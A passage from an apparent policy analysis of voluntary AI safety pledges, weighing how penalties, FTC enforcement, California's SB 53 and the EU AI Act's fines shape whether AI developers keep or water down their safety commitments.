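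The model also includes only the companies' gains and losses, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can come out as a risk worth taking. Suppose instead that one disaster would ruin both unsafe companies and harm everyone else by ten times what the two stood to gain. Unsafe conduct would then be better overall only if the risk were below about 3%. Dangers of that kind make the case much stronger for rules that also bind companies that refuse to sign.

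In this model, signing does not change a company's motives, so it cannot produce moral licensing. The model shows how sanctions could make companies do what they pledged. In practice, a penalty might also weaken moral consistency if managers came to think that they test their AI systems only to avoid punishment.

The Accord has no penalties of its own, but breaking it might still carry some legal risk. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force that oversees AI. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Han and colleagues mention this kind of enforcement as one way to support voluntary rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility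 will not be tolerated". A vague promise would be hard to enforce this way because the government would struggle to prove that a company had broken it.

### Laws that turn pledges into duties

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes part of the Seoul pledge compulsory. Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and far less for the largest developers.

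SB 53 largely enforces what each company has chosen to promise. A developer can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law therefore makes companies more likely to keep their promises, but it doesn't necessarily increase their effort. It could also encourage them to replace exact commitments with vague ones, which would undo the benefit of precise wording.

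The European Union's AI Act gives companies less freedom to set their own terms. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

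Legal duties stop effort from falling below the required minimum, but a company that would have done more can still cut back to that minimum. Signing the European code might even make this easier, because the Commission has said that signers will benefit from increased trust. If officials then ask signers fewer questions, they will be less likely to notice a decline in work that the code describes only loosely.
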